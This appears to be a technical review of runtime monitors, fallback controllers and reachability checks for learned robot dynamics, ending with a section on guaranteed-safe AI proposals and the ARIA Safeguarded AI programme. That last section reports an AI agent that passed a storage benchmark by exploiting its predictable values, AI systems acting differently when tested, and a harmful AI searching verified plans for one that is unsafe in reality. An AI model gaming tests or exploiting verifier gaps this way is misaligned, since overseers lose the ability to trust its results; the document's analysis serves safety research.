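The switching scheme comes from software engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents the Simplex architecture, designed to let factories and defence systems replace software while it is running. A trusted safety controller stands by and takes over if the new software breaks the safety limits. The two controllers may issue different commands as long as both meet the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask can stand in for an aircraft's pressurised air. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues let audience members rewrite the software that was balancing an inverted pendulum and insert any bugs they liked.

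The switching rule uses the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the safety controller can keep the plant safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks this set by the state's maximum rate of change times the length of a time step, and switches to the safety controller when the state leaves the smaller set. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned controllers, with reachability computations fast enough to run during operation. These computations enclose the states the plant can reach from its current state before the next decision, and the system switches if the enclosure extends outside the recoverable set.

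Simplex protects the plant from a faulty controller, but the recoverable set comes from a model of the plant, and the basic architecture does not check that model.

### Monitors derived from the proof's own model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, address this with a method that turns a verified model into a formula for checking measurements.

Their running example is a water tank with level x, which overflows above m. At least every h seconds, a controller sets the flow f to a value between −1 and (m − x)/h, and a theorem prover shows that the tank never overflows. From the same model, ModelPlex derives a condition on the old level x, the new level x⁺, the chosen flow f⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺:

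−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/h, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ h.

If every pair of consecutive readings passes the run-time check, the model can reach each measured state, so the safety proof covers the run up to the latest reading.

ModelPlex produces three monitors. The model monitor evaluates this whole condition, so it detects when the plant departs from the model. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. The prediction monitor checks whether the plant could become unsafe before the next reading if its velocity differed from the model's by up to a stated amount.

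Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with the first two monitors, using m = 1 and a reading every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second raised the level 0.1 above the prediction, which the model monitor detected at 14 seconds. The level was still below the maximum, so the fallback could drain the tank in time. If the controller had commanded an inflow that would fill the tank to the brim during that cycle, the tank would have overflowed before the 14-second reading. A prediction monitor that allowed for a disturbance of 0.05 would have rejected that command in advance.

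Run-time checks still require an error bound. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no controller can guarantee safety if the plant may deviate from the model without limit between readings. The engineer needs a second bound, larger than ε, that holds even after the model has failed. This bound can be crude because it only has to cover the time until the fallback takes effect, and the engineer can often derive it from physical limits, such as the greatest force a motor can produce.

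Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always derive the monitors when the model's differential equations are solvable, but the equations of a neural ODE generally are not. An engineer could instead compute a short flowpipe of the differential inclusion, starting from the previous reading, and check that the new reading lies inside it.

### Detecting the violation and switching in time

The switch keeps the plant safe under three conditions:

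- The monitor detects the violation.
- The handover starts while the fallback can still keep the plant safe.
- The engineer has verified the fallback against a model that holds in the situation that caused the switch.

The fallback needs more room the longer it takes to detect a violation and switch. Suppose a vehicle's velocity error exceeds the assumed bound by 0.5 m/s, and detection and switching take 0.2 seconds. By then the vehicle may be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m outside its flowpipe, so the flowpipe must stay at least 0.1 m inside the recoverable set. If nearby trajectories separate exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, the Grönwall bound raises this margin to 0.12 m.

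The 0.2 seconds must include the wait for the next reading, the computation and the response of the actuators. For a three-computer version of Simplex, Sha and colleagues prove that a faulty computer loses control within twice the longest sampling period after its violation becomes detectable. With readings every 0.05 seconds, this switch alone can take 0.1 seconds. Adhikary and Dey (2026) observe in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing backup controller designs set no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe trajectory.

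The margin has to cover speed as well as position. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 10 m. If an unmodelled slope accelerates it by 1 m/s² for 0.2 seconds before it brakes, it travels only 0.02 m further than predicted in that time, but its speed is then 10.2 m/s, so it needs 10.4 m to stop. The margin must therefore be 0.42 m.

If the slope continues, the car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 13 m to stop. A fallback verified only on level ground then fails, even though the monitor raised the alarm in time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that physical faults can also change the plant's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. Braking is a simpler task than driving, so the engineer may be able to verify the fallback with a much larger error bound than the main controller's.

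Sensor noise can hide a violation. If each position reading may be off by 0.01 m, a check that compares two readings needs an alarm threshold 0.02 m above ρ to rule out false alarms. With readings 0.1 seconds apart, a sustained excess of 0.2 m/s adds only 0.02 m per reading and may never trigger an alarm. Comparing readings one second apart lowers the largest excess that can go undetected to 0.02 m/s, but takes longer to detect a large error, so an engineer would run both checks.

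### Disagreement within an ensemble of models

A residual is available only after the plant has moved. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter that uses a signal available before the robot acts. UNISafe extends the latent-space filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which can fail outside its training data. In a simulation, Seo and colleagues trained a world model on data in which a car never entered a particular forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

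Seo and colleagues train several networks on the same data to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce. The measure of disagreement leaves out the randomness that each network predicts, so a familiar motion does not count as unfamiliar just because it is noisy. The filter treats any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure, like a collision, and steers away from it in advance.

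The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out trajectories that resemble the training data. For a new trajectory of the same kind, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, at most a fraction α_trans of its transitions exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed alarms, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar transitions.

In one test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter correctly classified 93 per cent of safe states and 95 per cent of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43 per cent, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85 per cent.

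Seo and colleagues also simulated a robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failures | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier latent filter | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes predicted randomness | 18% | 28% |

Fifty recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower were replayed on a real robot arm. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter.

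### Observed prediction error

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how an ensemble can miss an error that all its networks share. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated trajectories of a car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved at 1.5 times its training speed. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The car also crashed with the earlier latent filter and with ACoFi, which adjusts its safety threshold by comparing its safety value function with the target used to train it. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function and its target both came from the same wrong model.

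Cao and Bansal's filter compares the predicted latent state ẑₜ with the state zₜ inferred from the new image. It computes a radius from the recent errors eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖, then searches the ball of that radius around the next predicted state for the point with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the filter switches to a fallback policy. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

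They next simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The training data were 3,000 scripted runs, including 1,286 failures. With only the model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then changed the length of the model's time step or delayed its images by up to four steps. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these changes, but it often stalled the arm because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and significantly fewer failures than ACoFi and the earlier latent filter.

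In the hardware experiment, a robot arm's task was to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws through their own filter, UNISafe, ACoFi and the earlier latent filter. In each of three conditions, they tested every filter on 20 throws that had missed the bin and 20 that had landed in it, for 480 runs in total.

| Condition | Missed throws that the filters rescued |
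|---|---|
| Same kind of throw as in training | A significant number with every filter |
| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe, few with the other two |
| Images delayed by 10 steps, about 0.7 seconds | Best of the other three rescued 50% fewer than Cao and Bansal's |

The samples are so small that even 20 rescues out of 20 would establish only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rescue rate is above 86 per cent. The replayed actions also did not react to the filter's interventions, so the test could not reveal the stalling seen with UNISafe in simulation. Searching the ball raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

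### What adaptive conformal inference guarantees

Cao and Bansal set the radius with adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts its failure probability during the run. The radius qₜ is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the errors observed so far, and after each step

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. If more than one step in five is a miss, αₜ falls and the radius tends to grow.

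The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. When αₜ reaches 0, the rule makes the radius infinite, so a miss is impossible and αₜ rises again. When αₜ reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and over T steps the share of misses differs from α by at most

r = (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT).

This holds for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not. But it is weak, because an infinite radius on four steps out of five and an empty set on the fifth would satisfy it for α = 0.2.

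An infinite radius would make the filter useless, so Cao and Bansal cap it at a value from calibration trajectories, chosen so that in most of them at most a share α_traj of the errors exceed the cap. Their theorem states that, for a new trajectory exchangeable with the calibration ones, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

share of time steps with underestimated error ≤ α + α_traj + r.

In the hardware test, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, r is 0.113, so the theorem guarantees that in at least 75 per cent of runs the filter underestimates the error on at most 56 per cent of the steps. It does not guarantee safety at any particular step, and the underestimates may all fall in the half second of the throw. Even a step where the filter does not underestimate the error is not provably safe, because the safety value is learned. Cao and Bansal say that their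 method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They also note that exchangeability can fail if the calibration set lacks the fallback's recovery actions, which is a case of closed-loop shift.

### False alarms

A strict monitor can make a verified model useless. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a safety proof that assumes a ball loses no speed when it bounces. The monitor derived from this proof would raise an alarm at the first bounce of any real ball. Mitsch and Platzer avoid such alarms by including the expected sensor errors, clock drift and disturbances in the model before they prove it safe. Larger allowances for these reduce alarms but widen the flowpipe, so the safety proof may fail.

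A threshold that looks strict can still cause frequent interruptions. If 1 per cent of normal steps exceed it, a monitor that checks 15 times a second raises a false alarm about every 7 seconds. For one false alarm an hour, only 1 normal step in 54,000 can exceed the threshold. The engineer could require three alarms in a row before switching, but this adds 0.13 seconds of delay, which in the vehicle example increases the margin by 0.07 m.

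A false alarm may also leave the task unfinished. In some of Cao and Bansal's simulated runs, the fallback pulled the arm back safely, but the main policy then failed to finish the task because it had not been trained to resume from there.

### Errors that the current motion does not reveal

A residual measures the model's error only at the states and inputs that occur. Suppose a car drives onto ice at constant speed in a straight line. The fitted model predicts its motion almost perfectly, because the ice matters only when the car brakes or turns. The residual stays near zero until the monitor raises an alarm for another reason and the fallback brakes hard. The model error first appears during that braking, when the fallback has the least margin for it.

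Light test braking would reveal the ice earlier. Platzer describes a systematic way to do this with several candidate models. The controller takes only actions that the monitors of all the remaining models accept, and it discards a model when one of its predictions fails. It can also choose actions for which the models predict different outcomes, so each test rules some out. The safety proof requires that at least one candidate is right, or that the engineer can modify one to fit without invalidating its proof. Testing does not help when the sensors miss the variable that matters, as in the earlier example where the latent prediction error was always zero.

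### Fallbacks that are themselves learned

The safety of the scheme depends on the fallback controller, and engineers disagree about how to establish that safety. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some thoroughly verify the fallback and the switching logic, while others require no assumptions about the fallback. The fallback can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

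*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback controller with run-time checks, so the fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

Such a check needs a model to predict what the plant will do under the fallback's commands. If the alarm went off because the fitted model was wrong, a check based on that model is no longer reliable. The engineer can instead use the larger error bound that is meant to hold after the model fails, if some fallback plan is still safe under it.

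UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter both learn their fallback policies in the world model that the monitor checks. When the residual shows the model is wrong, control therefore passes to a policy trained on that model's predictions. The rescued throws show that this can work, perhaps because pulling an arm back depends less on the model's details than throwing does. But neither filter meets the condition that the fallback be verified against a model that holds after the switch. For an arm fixed to a table, an engineer may be able to meet it with a controller that stops the motors and applies the brakes. An aircraft in flight can't safely shut down this way, so its fallback needs a model of how it flies after the fault.

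## What hardware experiments have tested

Most results so far come from simulations, where the engineer knows the true dynamics. Nobody knows the true dynamics of a physical robot, so a trial on one can test the assumptions behind a guarantee. If the robot leaves a predicted set by more than the sensor error, the error bound used to compute that set was wrong for that run. The theorem may still be correct, because it covers only runs where the bound holds. If the robot stays inside the set, the trial supports the bound, but only for the initial states, inputs and surroundings that the engineer tried.

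Statistical guarantees allow some escapes. With 95 per cent coverage, one escape in 20 independent runs is normal, but four or more would occur only 1.6 per cent of the time. Ten runs without an escape show only that the escape rate is below 26 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

A run can also end safely even if the system leaves its flowpipe, as when a drone drifts out on the side away from an obstacle. A trial therefore tests the error bound directly only if the engineer compares the measured states with the flowpipe, or the measured errors with ε.

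### DiffReach and the pushing robot

Shen and Chou's DiffReach computes reachable sets for neural dynamics fast enough to use while a robot moves. Its sets record how the state variables vary together. Suppose the possible states are (s, s) for s between −1 and 1, and a network outputs the difference of the two variables. The output is always 0, but a tool that first replaces the set with a box gets the interval from −2 to 2. Earlier tools for neural controllers typically make this replacement before each network evaluation. DiffReach instead bounds the network above and below with linear functions of the same slope, so the output is a linear function of the original variables plus an interval, which the next step can use directly. A discrete-time network needs only one such evaluation per time step.

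The sets have a fixed format, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. For a discrete-time network, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than CROWN, a standard method for bounding networks, and its sets were nearly as tight.

The computation is also differentiable, so certified training can include the penalty on set size described earlier. The penalty is the logarithm of 1 plus the summed widths of the reachable sets over all time steps and state variables. For stability, training starts with one-step predictions and a large initial box, then lengthens the horizon and shrinks the box. On 1,000 random initial sets, the resulting models predicted almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets.

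The high-dimensional tests were simulations. One system was six quadrotors joined by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables. Over two seconds, the computed reachable sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Sampling misses part of the true reachable set, so the true ratio is smaller. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. For a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables, the sets for the position of the arm's tip were 1.8 and 2.0 times as wide as the sampled spread in the two directions. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts lowered these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

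Verification was harder over long horizons. The volume ratios reported earlier for the simulated quadrotor leave out the runs with infinite sets, which made up 42 per cent of the continuous-time runs and 24 per cent after splitting. An infinite set is sound but cannot prove safety. The dynamics in this test were textbook equations under a neural controller, so a neural ODE did not cause the infinite sets. The sets computed for the learned quadrotor model stayed within 1.9 times the sampled volume at every horizon, but that model works in discrete time, and Shen and Chou gave it only the three position coordinates as its state.

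The hardware experiment used a Kuka iiwa arm to push a T-shaped block. The five state variables are the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. About ten times a second, the planner samples many sequences of pushes, computes reachable sets for each, and penalises those whose sets violate a safety constraint. When it also refines the best plan with a gradient-based method, it runs about five times a second. The planner computes the reachable sets from a discrete-time network, while a neural ODE simulates the plant during training of the low-level controller.

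Shen and Chou call the hardware evaluation "qualitative". They show a successful run but don't report the number of trials or compare the block's measured positions with the sets. The training data came from Pymunk, a physics simulator, so the networks approximate the simulator. Nobody measured how closely the simulator or the networks match the real block.

Shen and Chou chose the disturbance sizes rather than deriving them from measured model error. They used 0.05 for the planner and 0.015 for the low-level controller in the simulated pushing tests, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the quadrotor. With the larger disturbances, planning with reachable sets and certified models succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models. This is evidence of robustness to the kind of disturbances they injected.

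The planner would need to be changed to account for model error, even if that error had been measured. It puts a box around the current state and propagates the box through the network without adding further error. If the model is wrong by up to 0.02 per step in the same direction, the real state can leave a box of half-width 0.05 in three steps, provided the model does not enlarge the box. Replanning resets the box, but the safety check on the rest of each plan still depends on it. The safety constraint is also only a penalty in the planner's objective, so the planner can select a plan that violates it if the alternatives score worse.

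### Conformant models of real robots

A research group in Munich tested conformant identification, the approach behind ConfID, on real robots. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied it to a six-joint Schunk arm. Their controller cancels the arm's known weight and inertia, so each joint should behave like a point mass with a commanded acceleration u. The model of one joint is

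q̇ = v + w₁, v̇ = u + w₂, y = q + e,

where q is the joint's angle, v its velocity and y the sensor reading. As in ConfID, a linear program finds the smallest sets for the disturbances w₁ and w₂ and the sensor error e that let the model reach every recorded reading.

The recordings lasted 33 minutes and 20 seconds, with a reading every 4 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues treated almost every reading as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases per joint. These cases overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent trials.

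The optimiser then chose the controller's gains and the disturbance sets together to make the final reachable set of the tracking error as small as the motors allowed. The team tested for closed-loop shift by running the new controller on the arm and checking whether the new readings fell inside the model's sets. If they didn't, the team added them to the data and repeated the procedure.

Liu and colleagues compared six versions of the model, all of which contained the initial recordings. Four left out the communication delay of one 4-millisecond cycle in each direction, and with these the optimiser chose gains so high that the real arm became unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a position gain of 10,000, compared with about 370 for the model that included both the delay and the velocity estimator. A model could agree with almost half a million test cases and still fail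 under the first new controller. As with Rohrs's lag, the recordings had hardly excited the missing dynamics. Reachset conformance does not guarantee that a controller that is stable on the model will be stable on the plant.

With the delay and the estimator included, the readings from the validation trajectory stayed inside the sets for all six joints at the first attempt. This supports the bound on the tracking error for movements like those recorded, but it does not give a probability that the next movement will stay inside. ConfID later provided such a probability for recordings of a larger robot.

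*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extended the method to robots that hit a surface. The model has five state variables: height, vertical velocity, contact force, horizontal position and angle. It switches between two sets of linear equations, one for free motion and one for contact, where the surface acts as a spring and damper. The disturbance sets cover errors during each phase and at the switch between them.

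Two three-joint robots each followed seven trajectories five times, for 70 runs. The robots hit a board at speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second, and each run produced 2,000 readings.

| Runs used to build the model | Runs compared with its sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, ten runs at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | Robot A at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s | All 15 runs inside |
| The same ten runs | Robot A at 0.25 m/s | Readings outside |
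| The same ten, plus one at 0.25 m/s | Robot A at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s | All runs inside |
| The same ten, plus one of robot B at 0.2 m/s | Both robots at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | Inside, except for robot B's height at 0.1 m/s |

The model worked at speeds between the recorded ones but failed at 0.25 metres per second, 25 per cent above the fastest of them. At that speed, the impact tilts the robot's mounting, an effect that neither the equations nor the recordings included. Adding one run at that speed fixed the model but raised the scaling factor for errors in the force reading from 154 to 240. A larger factor widens the force sets, which makes it harder to prove that the force stays below a limit, such as the 300 newtons that Tang and Althoff use as an example.

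Robot B's height left the reachable sets by less than 0.2 millimetres for 0.05 seconds. This is harmless in practice, but strictly speaking it refutes reachset conformance for that robot. The 15 runs at intermediate speeds are the cleanest test, because none of them were used to build the model. Even if they were independent draws from one distribution, they would show only that the failure rate is below 18 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

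### Neural ODEs with error bounds from data

Two studies from 2026 run a neural ODE on a robot together with an error bound computed from data. Both use the bound in a control barrier function without computing a flowpipe.

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, filter the commands of a surgical robot so that its instrument stays out of forbidden zones. The state is the instrument's position and orientation (six variables), and the action is its commanded velocity. They trained the neural ODE on 100 simulated demonstrations per task. Their error bound is the largest difference they observed between the measured and predicted velocity. A second barrier keeps the state inside the validity domain, which consists of all states within 0.5 of some demonstrated state.

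The theorem states that a robot that starts safe stays safe. The proof assumes that the second barrier keeps the model error below the observed maximum, but the error could exceed that maximum between samples. In simulation, contrary to the theorem, the filtered robot collided in 9 of 24 combinations of task, policy and forbidden zone, in up to 18 per cent of runs.

The simulations also show closed-loop shift in a neural ODE. For the two learned policies, switching on the filter raised the largest velocity error in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to a factor of 11. An engineer who measured the error without the filter would usually have set the bound too low.

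Hu and colleagues moved the model and the policy unchanged from simulation to a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a commercial surgical robot. Over ten trials, the unfiltered policy entered the forbidden zone every time and the filtered policy never did. The filter clearly helped, but with so few trials its true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Hu and colleagues report the velocity error only for simulation, so the trials do not show whether the bound held on the robot. The transfer may have been fairly easy, because a robot that follows its velocity commands well has dynamics close to ṡ = a, where s is the instrument's pose and a is the commanded velocity.

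In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) compute their error bound during flight from measurements of the real quadrotor. The 38-gram quadrotor flies a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The model combines known equations with a neural ODE that learns the remaining forces. A computer retrains the network about twice a second. It updates the conformal error bound ten times a second, using only readings that the current network was not trained on. The controller issues commands 100 times a second.

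The calibration readings come from successive moments of one flight, so they are not exchangeable. Pan and colleagues give recent readings more weight, which helps when the wind changes gradually but not in a sudden gust, when every calibration reading predates the change. Discounting older readings quickly also limits the coverage one can target. If each reading counts 0.9 times as much as the next, any target of 90 per cent or more gives an infinite bound.

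In the simulations, the coverage target was 60 per cent at each moment. If misses were independent, the probability of the bound holding for ten control steps in a row (a tenth of a second) would be 0.6 per cent. Real errors persist from step to step, so misses are not independent, and a miss does not always cause a collision. Even so, the guarantee applies to each moment, not to a whole flight.

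One of their two formulas for the bound also has a problem with units. It converts the error of a one-step prediction into a velocity error, but its proof uses predictions one time unit apart. If the model's velocity is wrong by a constant 1 and readings come every 0.01 seconds, the prediction error is 0.01 and the formula bounds the velocity error at 0.02, fifty times below its true value. Their other formula avoids this mistake by dividing by the time between readings, but it only approximates the true velocity.

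### The studies compared

| Study | Robot and state variables | Model | Source of the error bound | Hardware result | Does the stated guarantee cover the hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Chou | Kuka arm pushing a block, 5 | Discrete-time network for planning, neural ODE for training the controller | Chosen by hand | One successful run shown, not compared with the sets | No, only the learned dynamics |
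| Liu and colleagues | Six-joint arm, at least 2 per joint | Linear | Smallest sets containing 33 minutes of recordings | No escapes on the validation trajectory with the best model; instability with models that lacked the delay | For the recorded movements |
| Tang and Althoff | Two three-joint robots, 5 | Linear, with a switch at contact | Smallest sets containing 10 or 11 runs | 70 runs; escapes at the highest speed before retraining, and slightly for robot B | For the recorded runs; tests support it for robot A at speeds in between |
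| Hu and colleagues | Surgical robot, 6 | Neural ODE | Largest observed error | No collisions in 10 trials | Not established, because the observed maximum is not an upper bound |
| Pan and colleagues | 38-gram quadrotor, 6 in the simulated version | Known equations plus a neural ODE | Conformal bound updated in flight | Kept its distance from two obstacles in strong wind | At best at each moment, with the chosen probability |

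Two of the five studies test a neural ODE with an error bound computed from data, and only Pan and colleagues compute that bound from the plant's own motion. None of the five widens a neural ODE's flowpipe by a measured error bound and checks it against recorded states of a robot. The latent safety filters that ran on real arms do not provide this check either, because they have no proven reachable sets. The two conformance studies come closest because they compare reachable sets with measurements, but their models are linear.

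## World models in guaranteed-safe AI proposals

A reachability proof checks a robot's controller against a model of the robot. Some AI safety researchers want a similar check for much more capable AI systems, where an AI's output takes effect only after a proof that it does no harm in a model of the world. Such a proof also has a soundness gap, and the system being modeled is whatever part of the world the AI can affect.

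### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines this family of approaches by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its environment, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation. The paper's examples include translating computer code, driving cars, screening DNA orders and stabilising the climate.

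They argue that testing alone cannot provide this assurance, because it assumes that inputs in use will resemble those in the tests. A powerful AI changes its surroundings, and it might also behave differently when it detects a test. They cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory rather than trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

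Each component has a counterpart in control verification:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Control verification |
|---|---|
| World model | Fitted model with its error bound |
| Safety specification | Unsafe set |
| Verifier | Reachability tool |
| AI system's policy | Controller |
| Run-time monitor and backup system | Monitor and fallback controller |

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The distributions describe chance, and the set covers uncertainty that can't be assigned probabilities. The discrete-time form of the differential inclusion is a special case that allows, for state x and input u, every next state within ρ of the fitted model's prediction.

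Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them conservatively. In control, the error bound ε provides this over-approximation, and without it the guarantee holds only for the model.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column adds each one's closest counterpart in control.

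| Level | World model | Counterpart in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Testing a controller without a model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural ODE fitted to recordings |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A weighted set of candidate models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Textbook equations with fitted parameters |
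| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract physical laws | A neural abstraction with a proven ε |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A limit on the controller's own commands |

The scale ranks how people build and check a model, not how large its error is. A level 3 model can have a larger error than a level 1 model if the experts overlooked something.

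The paper also suggests ways to validate learned models. Besides the credence test at level 2, developers could favour theories that survive translation into natural language and back, so that people can inspect them. They could also use sampling to estimate how far a neural network is from the exact Bayesian answer. These checks compare the model with other models, human judgement or an ideal calculation from the same data, and none bounds how far the model is from the real world. Run-time monitoring compares the model with the real world, but only along the path the system takes.

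For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification must also forbid the system from leaving the domain where the physical theories are known to be accurate. This amounts to requiring that the tube stay inside the validity domain D.

A footnote shows how the guarantee could account for model uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most p at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent would require p to be about 0.00001. The bound p must hold at each step given that the model has been right so far, and it must hold under the policy in use, which closed-loop shift can prevent.

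### The state of the programmes in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, specialised AI systems that could use those tools, and applications in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the second part because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so the planned capabilities would probably arrive without special funding. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it is backing eight projects with £22 million. Existing physical projects, including one that has built mathematical models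 of pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end.

Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann (2026) writes in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its later goals still include certified combinations of a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller.

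The reasons ARIA gave for its change of course concern the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that physical world models failed. It does mean that the programme will produce less evidence about them. Software is an easier place to start because people wrote most of the environment's rules, but a model of that environment can still differ from the real one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof that a program survives a crash may assume that a storage device saves data in a way that it does not.

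More than 100 researchers and officials, including Dalrymple, contributed to the research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes world models with formal guarantees as promising but says they "remain challenging to construct". It also concludes that current methods for quantitative and formal verification cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

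### How the known difficulties scale

Most of the evidence about fitted models comes from simulated systems with one to a few dozen state variables. Applying it to AI systems that act in the wider world is extrapolation, and the four main difficulties do not all carry over in the same way.

As the number of variables grows, the need for data rises fastest for black-box models. A worst-case bound that assumes only a Lipschitz constant needs about a trillion samples in 12 dimensions, and a power grid or a supply chain has far more variables. Known structure can reduce the number enormously, as it did for the simulated quadrotor, so the difficulty depends on how much known science can be built into the model. Conformal bounds do not depend on dimension, but they need many independent runs under the same conditions, which are possible for a warehouse robot but not for a national economy.

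A more capable AI also exploits model error more, because it searches more plans and finds more of the places where the model is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a data storage program. The agent's version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The agent had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so its program regenerated them on request instead of storing them. The test environment served as the world model in this example, and the agent's solution worked only inside it.

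If no worst-case error bound rules out unsafe plans that pass verification, the verifier can limit the AI's choice of plans. Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes proving that a solution is unique as well as correct, so that the AI can only submit it or decline to answer. Suppose that 1,024 plans pass verification and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe in reality. An AI that wants to cause harm and knows the real system then has a 64 per cent chance of finding an unsafe plan, compared with 0.1 per cent if only one plan passes. Physical control problems usually have many nearly identical safe plans. An engineer could make the answer unique by asking for the optimal plan, such as the one that uses the least energy, but that plan tends to lie at the edge of the model's safe region, where a small model error matters most.

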